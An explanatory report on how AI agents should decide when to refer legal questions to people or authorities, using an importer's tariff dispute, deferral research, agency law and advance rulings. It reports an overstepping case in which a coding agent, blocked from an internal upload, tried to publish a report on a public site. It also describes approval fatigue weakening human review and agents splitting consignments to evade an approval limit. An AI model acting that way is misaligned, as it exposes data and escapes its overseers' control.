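The answer the importer gets may be wrong. If the importer follows a private adviser who picks the wrong heading one time in ten, asking costs $1,150 plus a tenth of $9,600 and a tenth of $7,200, or $2,830. That is still much less than $7,200, but the range in which asking is worthwhile shrinks to between about 10 and 73 per cent. A ruling that binds the customs authority is worth more at the same error rate. If it wrongly puts the device under the instrument heading, the importer pays no penalty. Only the opposite error then adds to the expected cost, which falls to $1,870, so the legal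 protection is worth $960 in this example.

A formal ruling may also cost more. If it costs $5,000 and covers a single shipment, asking pays only when p is between about 21 and 58 per cent, assuming again that the answer is right. If the same ruling covers ten identical shipments, it costs $500 per shipment, and the range widens to between about 2 and 96 per cent. An agent that treats every shipment as a new question will miss this. With p at 15 per cent, filing as an instrument has an expected cost of $3,600, so the agent would decide each time against buying a $5,000 ruling. After ten shipments, it would have exposed the importer to $36,000 in expected penalties.

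### Why the least certain case may not be the best one to refer

It is tempting to give the agent a simpler rule, that it should stop whenever its confidence falls below some level. Lin and colleagues trace the formal version to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied a classifier that may either answer or abstain. Every mistake costs 1, and abstaining costs a fixed amount λ, which is less than one half. The best policy is to abstain when

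max Pr(y | x) < 1 − λ

Here x is the case and the left-hand side is the probability of the most likely answer, y. If the classifier answers, its expected loss is the chance that y is wrong, so it should abstain when that chance exceeds λ. If abstaining is a tenth as bad as a mistake, the classifier should answer only when y is at least 90 per cent likely to be right.

Chow's rule fits holding back, where nobody answers and the price is the same each time. An agent that asks is passing the case to someone else, who may or may not do better. Research on *learning to defer* builds this into the objective, which Lin and colleagues write as

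minimise E[(1 − r(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y) + r(x) · (ℓ(m(x), y) + c)]

The model's answer is f(x), the expert's answer is m(x), and ℓ is the loss from an answer when the correct one is y. r(x) is 1 if the system hands the case to the expert and 0 if it keeps it, c is the cost of asking, and E is the average over all cases. This average is smallest when the system hands over the cases where its own expected loss is greater than the expert's plus c.

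So the best case to refer is the one where the other decision-maker's advantage in accuracy most exceeds the burden of asking. Suppose that burden is equivalent to losing five percentage points of accuracy. If the agent has a 52 per cent chance of being right about one product and the expert has a 55 per cent chance, the agent should keep the case, even though its answer is little better than a guess. If the agent has an 85 per cent chance of being right about another product and the expert has a 99 per cent chance, the agent should ask.

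Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived this rule for a cheap model that can pass a case to a more expensive one, and worked out when a simple confidence threshold is good enough. A threshold works, for example, if the second model is equally reliable on every case. It can fail if the second model is a specialist, because the first model may then send it hard cases on which it does even worse. It can also fail if the correct answers are partly random, since both models are then guessing and paying for the second gains nothing, or if new cases differ from the training data.

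An open legal question resembles the random case when the agent consults another forecaster, because a second model, or even a good lawyer, may have no better idea which tariff heading customs will choose. But the customs authority can make that choice, so asking it can be worthwhile even when a second forecast is not.

The importer's figures give another reason not to rely on uncertainty alone. The agent is least certain when p is one half, but asking is worth most when p is one third, because the two mistakes cost different amounts and a confidence score doesn't reflect that difference.

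Developers can train a system to apply the deferral rule, but Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that common training methods based on confidence may not find the best policy even with unlimited data. They instead treated "defer" as one more answer the model can learn to give. They also added a setting that gives less weight to examples the expert already gets right, so that the model concentrates on the expert's mistakes.

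An agent may also have to choose whom to ask and what information to buy for them. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), each expert and each source of advice has a fee, and the system compares the expected total cost of every pairing of expert and advice before it sees any advice. An expert who seems a worse choice can become the best one if the right information improves their answer enough to justify its price. For example, the importer's own compliance manager might be a better choice with a $400 laboratory report on the sensor than an outside lawyer without one.

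### Asking before an irreversible step

These rules treat a decision as a single event, but an agent takes many steps, some of which it cannot undo. Lin and colleagues explain that the benefit of deferring is greatest before the agent commits and may shrink as side effects accumulate. An answer that arrives before the agent files can save the importer from both the penalty and the overpaid duty, but once the agent has filed under the wrong heading, it may only establish how much the importer owes.

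Asking first is worth less if a mistake is easy to reverse. Suppose the importer could file under the lamp heading and later recover any overpaid duty through a claim that costs $1,000. If the lamp heading has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the expected cost of that filing would fall from $7,200 to $600, which is less than the $1,150 cost of asking. The agent should then file and let the importer argue about the heading afterwards. It should not do the same with the instrument heading, because the importer cannot undo a penalty.

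If the agent waits for more evidence before asking for help, it may find that it didn't need help. But it may also take an irreversible step in the meantime, such as submitting a filing, after which even an accurate warning is of little use.

For this reason, some researchers want agents to estimate how much a particular step, such as asking or stopping, would improve the result, rather than the risk of failure. Lin and colleagues describe a proposal that calls this the *intervention advantage*. For example, two shipments might each have a 40 per cent chance of carrying the wrong heading, but the agent is still drafting the declaration for one, while the other has already cleared customs. A rule based on risk treats them alike, although asking a question can prevent the mistake only in the draft.

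The same reasoning applies to choosing which question to ask. Lin and colleagues describe a method in which the agent picks the question whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty that affects the decision, and asks it only if the gain exceeds the cost. If neither heading depends on who made the sensor's chip, the agent has no reason to ask, even if it doesn't know.

### Experiments with agents that ask for help

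*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on how well agents choose when to ask for help. Among cases where help would have improved the agent's answer, it measures the share in which the agent went without it, called missed support. The paper proves that an agent can keep missed support below a chosen limit with the fewest requests by asking whenever the chance that help would improve its answer exceeds a threshold.

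Nobody knows that chance in advance, so their system learns it. For each task, the agent first answers alone, and the system scores how likely help is to improve the answer. If the score is above the current threshold, the agent asks for help. If it is below, the agent still asks occasionally, at random, because the system can't find out whether help would have improved the answer without getting it. The system then adjusts the threshold and the score.

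Kiyani and colleagues tried this on medical diagnosis, questions about data tables, household planning and difficult mathematics, with three models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini). In the baseline, each model decided for itself when to ask. They set their own system to miss helpful support as often as the baseline did, then compared how often each asked. The version that learned from the text of the task asked less often than the baseline in all 12 combinations of task and model. The version that used only the model's stated confidence sometimes asked less often than the baseline and sometimes much more often. They concluded that all the agents struggled to tell when help would be useful, even if they used it well once they had it. The models are small or old by late-2026 standards, so stronger ones may judge better. Counting missed cases also gives a $50 mistake the same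 weight as a $50,000 one.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) studied deferral in the middle of a task. Its agent used a cheaper model by default and passed a step to a larger one when the cheaper model's output probabilities indicated too much uncertainty. On 400 simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment, the cheaper model, Qwen3-80B, completed 68.3 per cent alone for $9.22. When it could defer to Qwen3-480B, it completed 79.0 per cent for $15.39. The larger model alone completed 79.3 per cent for $52.44. With the most successful uncertainty measure, the agent deferred only about 15 per cent of steps.

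Much of that gain came from occasionally using the larger model, since deferring steps at random raised success to 76.0 per cent. The difference between that and 79.0 per cent is about the size of the statistical error. The deferrals also tended to come late in a task, because the cheaper model grew less certain as it went further wrong. Late deferral is a drawback for an agent that should ask before it files. In a second environment, a maze with a locked door, deferring to GPT-5.2 raised success from 85.5 to 95.0 per cent, but GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0 per cent.

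Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derived a threshold for a "junior" model that can hand its work to a "senior" one. At the end of its work, the junior should escalate if its estimated chance of being right is below

q − γ/L

where q is the senior's chance of being right, γ is the cost of escalating and L is the cost of a wrong answer. With a senior that is right 90 per cent of the time and an escalation that costs 15 per cent as much as a mistake, the threshold is 75 per cent. Earlier in the work, the threshold also depends on how much effort remains and on how much the junior might learn by continuing.

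Shaikh tested a simplified version on 257 programming tasks. The junior, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 62.3 per cent alone, and the senior, with 7 billion, solved 80.9 per cent. With escalation, the junior passed 37 per cent of the tasks to the senior, and the pair solved 74.7 per cent. Together they generated slightly less text than the junior did alone, because the junior abandoned failing attempts early. But text from the larger model costs more to produce, so the real saving is less clear. The test used only one set of tasks and one pair of models.

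The senior also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior failed, so no escalation rule could have rescued those 43. Confident mistakes are another problem. When Shaikh simulated them by making 30 per cent of the junior's failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent, and the junior escalated 37 per cent of the time instead of 47.

In *ReDAct*, in Shaikh's test and in the mathematics task of Kiyani and colleagues, the expert is a stronger model. Piatrashyn and colleagues chose this to keep their system fully autonomous. These results are good evidence that an agent can save money by seeking second opinions selectively. They provide little evidence about asking an accountable person, who may take days to reply, may have many other questions to review, and can make a decision that binds the organisation or the authority.

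### How uncertain standards distort caution

Even without AI agents, people misjudge how careful to be when the law is unclear. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that an uncertain legal standard can produce too much caution or too little.

Suppose that the importer has a duty to take reasonable care in checking its products, and nobody knows exactly how much checking a court would require. Let P be the chance that the court finds the importer liable and D the damages it would then pay, which equal the harm done. If the importer checks a little more, it gains in two ways:

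gain = P × (fall in D) + (fall in P) × D

The public benefits from the whole reduction in harm, but the importer counts only the fraction P of it, since it might escape liability anyway, and so it takes too little care. The second term has the opposite effect. More checking lowers the chance that the importer is liable at all, so it may check more than the reduction in harm justifies.

If the importer knows roughly what the standard requires, it will tend to take too much care, because a little extra makes liability much less likely. When a court could set the standard almost anywhere, extra care changes the odds very little, so the importer will tend to take too little. An agent that minimises its principal's expected costs will make the same errors. A clear official answer can correct them if the official gets the standard right.

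*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* finds that greater legal uncertainty hurts firms if larger violations are more likely to draw enforcement or bring larger sanctions. But uncertainty benefits firms that care only about average results and act only after a cautious regulator has approved. This may be because an unexpectedly favourable answer lets such a firm go ahead, while an unfavourable one leaves it where it was.

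Private advice can also affect compliance differently from an official answer. *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that firms tend to take more compliant positions when there is less uncertainty, but that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. A regulator can respond by clarifying the law or by repeating that it is still ambiguous. If AI agents make private advice very cheap, that is a reason not to treat asking counsel as a substitute for asking the authority.

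### What the cost comparison omits

The worked example assumed that customs finds every wrong declaration. If customs checked only one declaration in twenty, a purely self-interested importer would put the expected penalty at $480 instead of $9,600, and filing under the cheaper heading would cost less than asking. But the agent should leave the odds of inspection out of this calculation, as it does in its legal forecast. Importers may also have other strategic reasons for not asking, such as avoiding attention.

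The figures also leave out harm to third parties. Suppose that goods under the instrument heading skip an electrical safety check, and that wrongly skipping it would do an expected $100,000 of harm to the people who buy the lamps. Adding that to the penalty raises the cost of a wrong instrument filing to $124,000, so asking becomes worthwhile once the chance that the lamp heading is right exceeds about 1 per cent, instead of 4.8 per cent. The formula can include such harm only if somebody estimates it, and the importer has little reason to. If other importers can read the answer, the benefit to all of them may justify a question that isn't worth $1,150 to this importer alone.

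The right to decide is harder to quantify. In the learning-to-defer formula, an expert adds value only by making fewer or less serious mistakes. Under that formula, an agent that could predict customs rulings as accurately as the officials who issue them would never ask. But even a perfect forecast would not give the agent authority to choose a tariff heading, and importers could not appeal against the forecast as they can against an official's decision.

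A designer could add a penalty for bypassing the authority, but with any fixed penalty, a large enough saving would still justify the bypass. It seems better to settle in advance which decisions the agent must always refer to the authority, such as one that would set the treatment of a whole class of goods, and to let the agent weigh asking against acting or holding back for the rest. The list of mandatory referrals has to be short, or the agent will lose the speed that made it worth using.

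## Sending the question to an accountable person in the organisation

Most questions that an AI agent passes on will go first to somebody in the organisation it works for. That person can supply a missing fact, decide how much risk to accept, or take the question to a lawyer or an authority. Human agents also ask someone in their organisation first, and the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has rules about when they should do so.

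### The duty to seek clarification

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the best-known summary of American agency law, has a basic rule that an agent may act only within the authority the principal has given and must follow the principal's lawful instructions (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). The scope of that authority is partly a matter of interpretation, because it covers what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want when the agent decides how to act (section reproduced by Open Casebook).

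*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that when a reasonable human agent cannot tell what an instruction means, the agent may have a duty to ask the principal for clarification. The paper relies on agency-law scholar Deborah DeMott's chapter *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014). Not every vague instruction triggers the duty. Some principals are vague on purpose because they expect the agent's training to make the agent the better judge when the time comes. Asking also takes up the principal's time.

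Kolt pairs this with a duty to inform. A human agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to have, or that are material to the agent's work. Suppose the importer told its agent to "clear the lamps as cheaply as possible". The agent should ask whether that includes taking a 40 per cent chance of a $24,000 penalty. The importer can answer that question even if it cannot say which heading is correct, and the agent should also tell it that there are two candidates.

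AI agents receive instructions that are just as incomplete. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without saying which site, which customers or what kinds of deal. He suggests that developers could train "humble" agents, which remain uncertain about what their principals want and so are more likely to ask. He is less sure how the duty to inform would apply to AI agents, because it is hard to find out what an AI system "knows", a problem O'Keefe also raised.

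Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying these rules directly to software. They instead treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for ways to engineer software that does both. *AI Agents are not ready* makes a stronger objection, that the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience presuppose judgment and self-protective motives, which AI agents lack. If that is right, a duty to ask is not enough to make an AI agent ask. A human clerk may ask because she fears being blamed for a wrong guess, but an organisation that uses an AI agent has to specify when the agent must stop and ask, and make sure that somebody is there to answer.

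### Choosing who may decide

Under the Restatement, an agent must obey the principal and the people whom the principal designates. The importer should make those designations before the first question arrives. The candidates can do different things:

- The user, such as the shipping clerk who gave the agent the task, can explain what an instruction meant and find missing facts. A clerk seldom has authority to risk a penalty.
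- The operator is the team or outside firm that configures and runs the agent. It can pause the agent or change its permissions, but a software supplier should not choose the importer's position on customs duty.
- Counsel can assess how strong each reading is, although counsel's opinion usually gives the importer less legal protection than an official statement would. In many organisations, counsel advises and a manager decides.
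- A compliance officer, who is responsible for keeping the organisation within the law, can decide if the organisation has given the post that power.

Suppose the importer authorises its compliance manager to accept a possible loss of up to $50,000 on a consignment. The finance director acts as her deputy and decides on anything larger. If the manager refuses a request, the agent may not take it to the finance director in the hope of approval. Kolt and colleagues also leave open who should determine which country's law an AI system follows in a given case, so a company that trades across borders needs to name someone to decide that too.

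The question can get lost before it reaches any of these people, because agents often hand parts of a task to other AI agents. Kolt asks whether a subagent should disclose information only to the agent that created it or also to the human principal. If the subagent that reads the tariff reports its doubts only to the agent that fills in the form, that agent may leave them out of its summary. It is safer to send the manager the subagent's own account with the request.

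### Writing the request

Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal may consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, such as taking a commission from the other side. The consent counts only if the agent acted in good faith and disclosed every material fact that it knew, or should have known, would affect the principal's judgment. An AI agent can apply the same standard when it asks a manager for a decision, although the rule concerns disloyalty rather than legal doubt. If the manager approves a filing without knowing that it could lead to a penalty, the agent should not treat that as approval.

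On Tuesday at 10:00, the import agent sends the compliance manager this request:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Which tariff heading to declare for the sensor lamps, or whether to ask customs first |
| Planned act | File an import declaration for 4,000 desk lamps worth $240,000 |
| Facts | The sensor measures the air and sends readings to a phone. The manufacturer confirmed on Monday that it works when the lamp is off. |
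| Case for "lamp" | Buyers put it on a desk to light their work, and shops sell it with other lamps. |
| Case for "measuring instrument" | The sensor works on its own, and the readings are why buyers pay more than for an ordinary lamp. |
| Sources checked | Tariff notes, published rulings and court decisions. The closest ruling concerns a lamp whose sensor only dims the bulb, and does not settle the question. |
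| Forecast | 40 per cent for "lamp", 60 per cent for "instrument", ignoring the odds of an inspection |
| If "instrument" is wrong | $12,000 in duty, which the importer owed anyway, and a $24,000 penalty |
| If "lamp" is wrong | $12,000 overpaid, with no way to reclaim it at present |
| Effect on others | None found. The same safety checks apply under both headings. |
| Deadline | Free storage ends on Friday at 17:00. |
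| Cost of delay | $150 a day in storage. After three weeks the customer cancels, which loses $10,000 of profit. |
| What can be undone | The importer can end storage at any time. It cannot withdraw a declaration once the goods have left the port. |
| Options | File as "lamp", file as "instrument", or store the goods and ask customs for about $1,150, including three days' storage |
| If nobody replies | The request goes to the finance director on Thursday at 12:00. If she has not replied by Friday at 12:00, the agent stores the goods and files nothing. |

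The agent sets the response time by counting back from the deadline, leaving the deputy a full day. If nobody replies, the agent falls back on the option that keeps the others open, and it never treats silence as approval. The fallback also has a deadline, because storage stops being a low-risk choice when the customer is about to cancel. The agent should ask again well before the three weeks are up.

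An organisation may want an exception for emergencies. Kolt describes one in agency law that lets a human agent appoint a subagent without permission if the agent cannot reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests. An importer could write a similarly narrow rule for goods that are about to spoil. The rule would not apply just because an email was unread and storage would cost $150.

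On Wednesday at 11:20, the manager chooses to store the lamps and ask customs, because the importer expects four more consignments this year. The agent keeps the request exactly as she read it, along with her name, the time, her choice and her reason. It also records that the decision applies only to this model, and only while the sensor stays the same. It then logs what it did next, so that anyone can check whether it carried out her decision.

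### What the agent may do while it waits

The simplest course is to stop work on the disputed act and carry on with everything else. For example, a container of chairs can go ahead while the question about the lamps is unresolved.

The agent may also complete any part of the job that it can reverse. It can draft both versions of the declaration, book storage and collect the photographs and manuals that customs might want. When judging whether a step is reversible, it has to consider legal effects as well as technical ones. It can easily delete a draft, but uploading one to the customs system might count as filing. If it emails the customer a promise that the lamps will arrive free of duty, a second email does not cancel that promise.

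A rule that stops agents before irreversible steps need not stop them often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool such as a search engine or an email program) by agents built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an import agent taking 200 actions a day would reach an irreversible step once or twice a day. The rate for customs work may be higher, since nearly half the sample came from software engineering.

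The agent's last option is to switch to a plainly lawful alternative. For example, it could offer the customer the importer's ordinary desk lamp, whose tariff heading nobody disputes. But an agent looking for a way round an obstacle can choose something worse than the original plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which its coding agent, Claude Code, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

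Auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead of the user, blocked that attempt and asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. An import agent needs a similar limit on how many alternatives it may try before it waits. It also needs a rule against splitting the lamps into smaller consignments to keep each one under the manager's $50,000 limit.

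### How many reviewers the questions need

A company with many agents may receive more requests from them than its staff can read. In an invented example, a company runs 1,000 agents, each takes 200 actions a day, and the agents escalate 0.5 per cent of those actions. That makes 1,000 questions a day. At six minutes each, they take 100 hours, a day's work for about 15 reviewers.

The general formula is

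reviewers = A × n × e × (1 − r) × t ÷ h

where A is the number of agents, n the actions each takes in a day, e the share they escalate, r the share of questions that earlier answers already cover, t the hours needed for each question, and h the hours of reviewing that one person can do in a day. The table uses 6.7 hours for h.

| Share escalated | Covered by earlier answers | Minutes per question | Hours a day | Reviewers |
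|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 6 | 100 | 15 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 20 | 67 | 10 |
| 2% | 80% | 6 | 80 | 12 |

Reusing answers makes the biggest difference, but three reviewers is an optimistic estimate. Earlier answers are likely to cover the easy, repetitive questions. If the remaining 200 questions take 20 minutes each, the company needs ten people. Questions also arrive unevenly. Three reviewers with 20 hours of work between them have no time to spare, so when a supplier redesigns 50 products on a Monday, the answers come late.

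Reuse also needs limits. The Restatement's rule on consent allows a principal to approve a specific act or a specified type of act that can reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the work. The manager could similarly approve a class, such as all lamps whose sensor only dims the bulb, but she should define the class herself rather than leave the agent to infer it from one answer. A human agent's authority also ends when the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. A stored answer should likewise lapse when the product or the tariff changes. Somebody should recheck a sample of stored answers, since a wrong one will affect every shipment that relies on it.

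The company could also make its agents less likely to ask. That saves reviewers' time immediately, but months later another department has to pay the penalties for wrong guesses. Whoever sets the escalation rate should therefore be accountable for both the reviewers' time and the penalties.

### How often deployed agents ask, and how often people approve

The most detailed published data on real agents comes from Anthropic, which sells the agents it measured. The data is mostly about programming and doesn't separate out legal questions.

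Anthropic's February 2026 study looked at 500,000 Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Another 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11 per cent were to get approval before acting. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also did the classifying, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons.

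New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when needed. That works well for code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version, but badly for a customs declaration, because an interruption after filing comes too late.

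People also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Among tool calls by agents built by outside developers, 87 per cent of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent of those on highly complex tasks.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the prompts. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

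Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. About 17 per cent refused it early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, regardless of session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it let through. Adding the testers' review to the automated check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught by less than one percentage point.

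Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a practice environment, with nothing of their own to lose. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that the automated check still missed 11 per cent of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about resistance to attacks.

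Evidence from outside experiments supports the same conclusion. By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* adds that approving every command becomes a bottleneck once agents work for hours or in parallel.

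Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to run a command. This suggests that people think harder about a proposal they can argue with, although the gap does not measure how well they spot mistakes, since some of the rejected plans were surely turned down over taste rather than danger. The import agent should therefore send the manager one request about how to classify the lamp instead of asking her to approve each box on the form.

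These results also make the invented company's staffing look worse. Fifteen reviewers sharing 1,000 questions would each get about 67 a day, and Anthropic's testers were catching almost nothing after 50. The 5 per cent figure doesn't apply directly, because spending six minutes on a written request is very different from quickly clicking on a command. But the company has no good reason to assume that reviewers will answer their sixty-seventh question as carefully as their first.

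An automated check could do some of this work, such as stopping the agent from filing a declaration while a request is open or returning a request that omits the cost of delay. The compliance manager still has to decide the open question, because the importer has given her, not the software, authority to accept the risk.

### Reviewers who take the blame without control

Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Another possible cause is automation bias, people's tendency to go along with an automated system even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Anthropic's experiment cannot distinguish automation bias from habit, haste or indifference to somebody else's test project. The remedy depends on the cause, since asking reviewers fewer questions would help those who are tired but might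 do little for those who trust the agent too much.

The request for the lamps sets out both cases but leaves out the agent's recommendation, so the manager has to form her own view first. The importer could show her the recommendation after she has entered her choice, and ask her to explain any change of mind. It can test whether this works by using Anthropic's method of planting an occasional request with a known mistake, such as a ruling that does not match the product. The importer should tell reviewers that it does this. If they miss most of the planted mistakes, it should look first at their workload and at how the agent writes its requests.

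The importer also needs to be fair to its reviewers. Suppose the agent had sent the manager one line, "Heading: measuring instrument. Confidence: 90 per cent. Approve?", along with 66 others that day. She approves it, customs imposes the penalty, and hers is the only name on the record. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for cases where the person nearest an automated system takes the blame for a result they had little power to change.

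*AI Agents are not ready* explains that users have little power over an agent because control is spread across the model, its standing instructions, its tools, its safety filters and the software that connects them, none of which the user can observe or modify. The paper therefore argues that the legal relationship of principal and agent does not fit AI agents. The manager can control the agent only through her answer to the request, so that answer has to have real power. She needs time to read the request, access to the sources behind it, a way to stop the agent, and the freedom to refuse without having to justify every late shipment. Desai and Riedl want agents to explain their actions beforehand as well as afterwards, so that users can prevent mistakes as well as reverse them.

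The importer can then divide responsibility according to what each person controlled. The manager is responsible for her judgment on the request she received, and whoever configured the agent for anything the agent left out of it. If the agent never searched last year's rulings and one of them covered the lamp, the saved request will show that the manager had no chance to consider that ruling.

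## Advance rulings from tax and customs authorities

The compliance manager has decided to ask customs about the lamp, so the importer will apply for an advance ruling. This is the first time the question has gone outside the company. Tax authorities also issue advance rulings, and lawyers and economists have studied these much more closely than customs rulings. *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (Givati, 2009) cites surveys in which seven of 20 OECD countries had no procedure for tax rulings in 1988, but only two of 30 lacked one in 2005.

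### Applying for a US private letter ruling

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues its advance rulings as private letter rulings and revises the procedure every year. The version in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) applies to requests received since 29 December 2025.

The ruling must concern the applicant's own tax position. A company cannot ask only about its customers' taxes, and the IRS ordinarily refuses requests from trade associations on behalf of their members. A lawyer, accountant or other qualified representative may sign the request, but the taxpayer must separately declare, under penalties of perjury, that the facts are true, correct and complete. For a company, an officer with personal knowledge of the facts must sign this declaration. An AI agent could therefore draft almost the whole file, but a person would still have to make the declaration.

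In its request, the taxpayer describes the transaction and the business reasons for it, attaches the contracts, and explains how each material fact bears on the question. It must say what it thinks the right answer is, even if it has no preference, and whether the law is uncertain. The IRS also strongly encourages the taxpayer to disclose authorities that contradict its view, and may refuse to rule if the taxpayer ignores a direct request for them. The IRS estimates that the paperwork takes 80 hours on average, and up to 200.

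The IRS will not answer every question. It generally declines:

- questions that published law already answers clearly, apart from some on corporate reorganisations
- hypothetical questions, and requests to compare alternative plans
- issues from an earlier return of the same taxpayer that are under examination or in court
- subjects on its published "no-rule" lists, often because the answer depends too heavily on the facts
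- questions that it cannot readily resolve before it issues a regulation or other guidance.

These limits exclude the easiest questions and many of the hardest. The IRS may still rule when the answer is not reasonably certain if it thinks a ruling would serve tax administration, but a taxpayer whose legal question is unsettled has no right to an answer. The IRS can also refuse because it lacks staff, and its policy changes. According to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Cautions on Scope of ‘Significant-Issue’ Ruling Program* (2026), an official said in June 2026 that the agency might resume rulings on "significant issues" within corporate transactions but would not examine every issue a company raised.

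The taxpayer pays a fee when applying and seldom gets it back. Givati reports that the standard fee rose from nothing before 1987 to $10,000 in 2007. By the early 2020s it was $38,000, with a discount for people on lower incomes. If clearly established rules answer the question, a taxpayer can sometimes get a determination letter from an IRS operating division instead, which costs $275 under *Rev. Proc. 2026-1*.

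An IRS lawyer contacts the taxpayer within 21 days of the file reaching the right branch and, where possible, gives the branch's tentative view. If the IRS asks for more information, the taxpayer normally has 21 days to send it before the IRS closes the case. The taxpayer is entitled to one conference, which nobody may record, and has no right to appeal to a higher official. The ruling has no general deadline. Givati reported that few arrived within 90 days and that complex or novel requests could take from six months to a year. The IRS rarely handles a request ahead of others, and a closing date that the parties chose themselves is not a good enough reason to do so.

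Before issuing an unfavourable ruling, the IRS tells the taxpayer its conclusion and allows ten days to withdraw the request. If the taxpayer withdraws after the IRS has formed an adverse opinion, the IRS generally notifies the officials who would examine the taxpayer's return, and it may give them its views. It generally doesn't notify them if the taxpayer states in writing that it has abandoned the transaction.

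### What the letter protects

A taxpayer with a ruling attaches it to the tax return. The examiner checks whether the return follows the ruling, whether the taxpayer described the facts accurately and carried out the transaction substantially as proposed, and whether the law has changed. An examiner who thinks the ruling is wrong must send the matter back to the office that issued the ruling.

The IRS can revoke a letter ruling it later considers mistaken. It does so retroactively if the taxpayer misstated or omitted a controlling fact, or if the facts turned out to be materially different. Otherwise, it generally does not apply the revocation to past transactions if the law has not changed, the ruling concerned a proposed transaction, and the taxpayer relied on it in good faith and would be harmed by a retroactive change. Oral advice from an IRS employee carries no such protection.

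A taxpayer generally cannot rely on a private letter ruling issued to someone else, because the tax code forbids using or citing these rulings as precedent. Shareholders, however, may rely on a ruling about their own company's reorganisation for directly related items on their returns. A practical reason for the ban is that the IRS writes each letter for one applicant's facts and removes identifying details before publishing it, so an outsider cannot be sure that the two cases match.

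Lawyers still read letters issued to other taxpayers. Givati quotes a 1962 opinion in which the Supreme Court said that taxpayers could not rely on other people's rulings, but that such rulings did reveal how the agency interpreted the statute. Lower courts have since used them as evidence of the agency's interpretation. An AI agent can therefore use a letter on a near-identical transaction to improve its forecast of the agency's position.

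### Customs rulings

Customs rulings are quicker, and a treaty sets minimum terms for them. Article 3 of the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, requires members to rule on a product's tariff classification or origin when an applicant submits a complete written request. Each member must publish how long it will take to rule and how long its rulings last. It may refuse if the applicant's question is already before an agency or court, or if a court has decided it, but must explain the refusal in writing. The ruling binds the authority in its dealings with the applicant. The authority can revoke it retroactively only if the applicant supplied incomplete, incorrect, false or misleading information.

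| | US private letter ruling | US customs ruling | EU binding tariff information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | No general deadline, often months | Usually 30 days, or 90 if headquarters decides | Up to 30 days to accept the application, then normally 120 to decide |
| Fee | Yes, often large | None | None, apart from costs such as laboratory tests |
| Validity | Until revoked or the law changes | Until revoked or the law changes | Three years, unless it ends earlier |
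| Who must follow it | The IRS | Customs officers at every US port | Customs authorities in all member states, and the holder |

The European version is unusual in that, since 2016, it has bound the holder as well as the authorities. An importer who dislikes the ruling cannot simply declare the goods under the heading it prefers, and has to appeal or comply.

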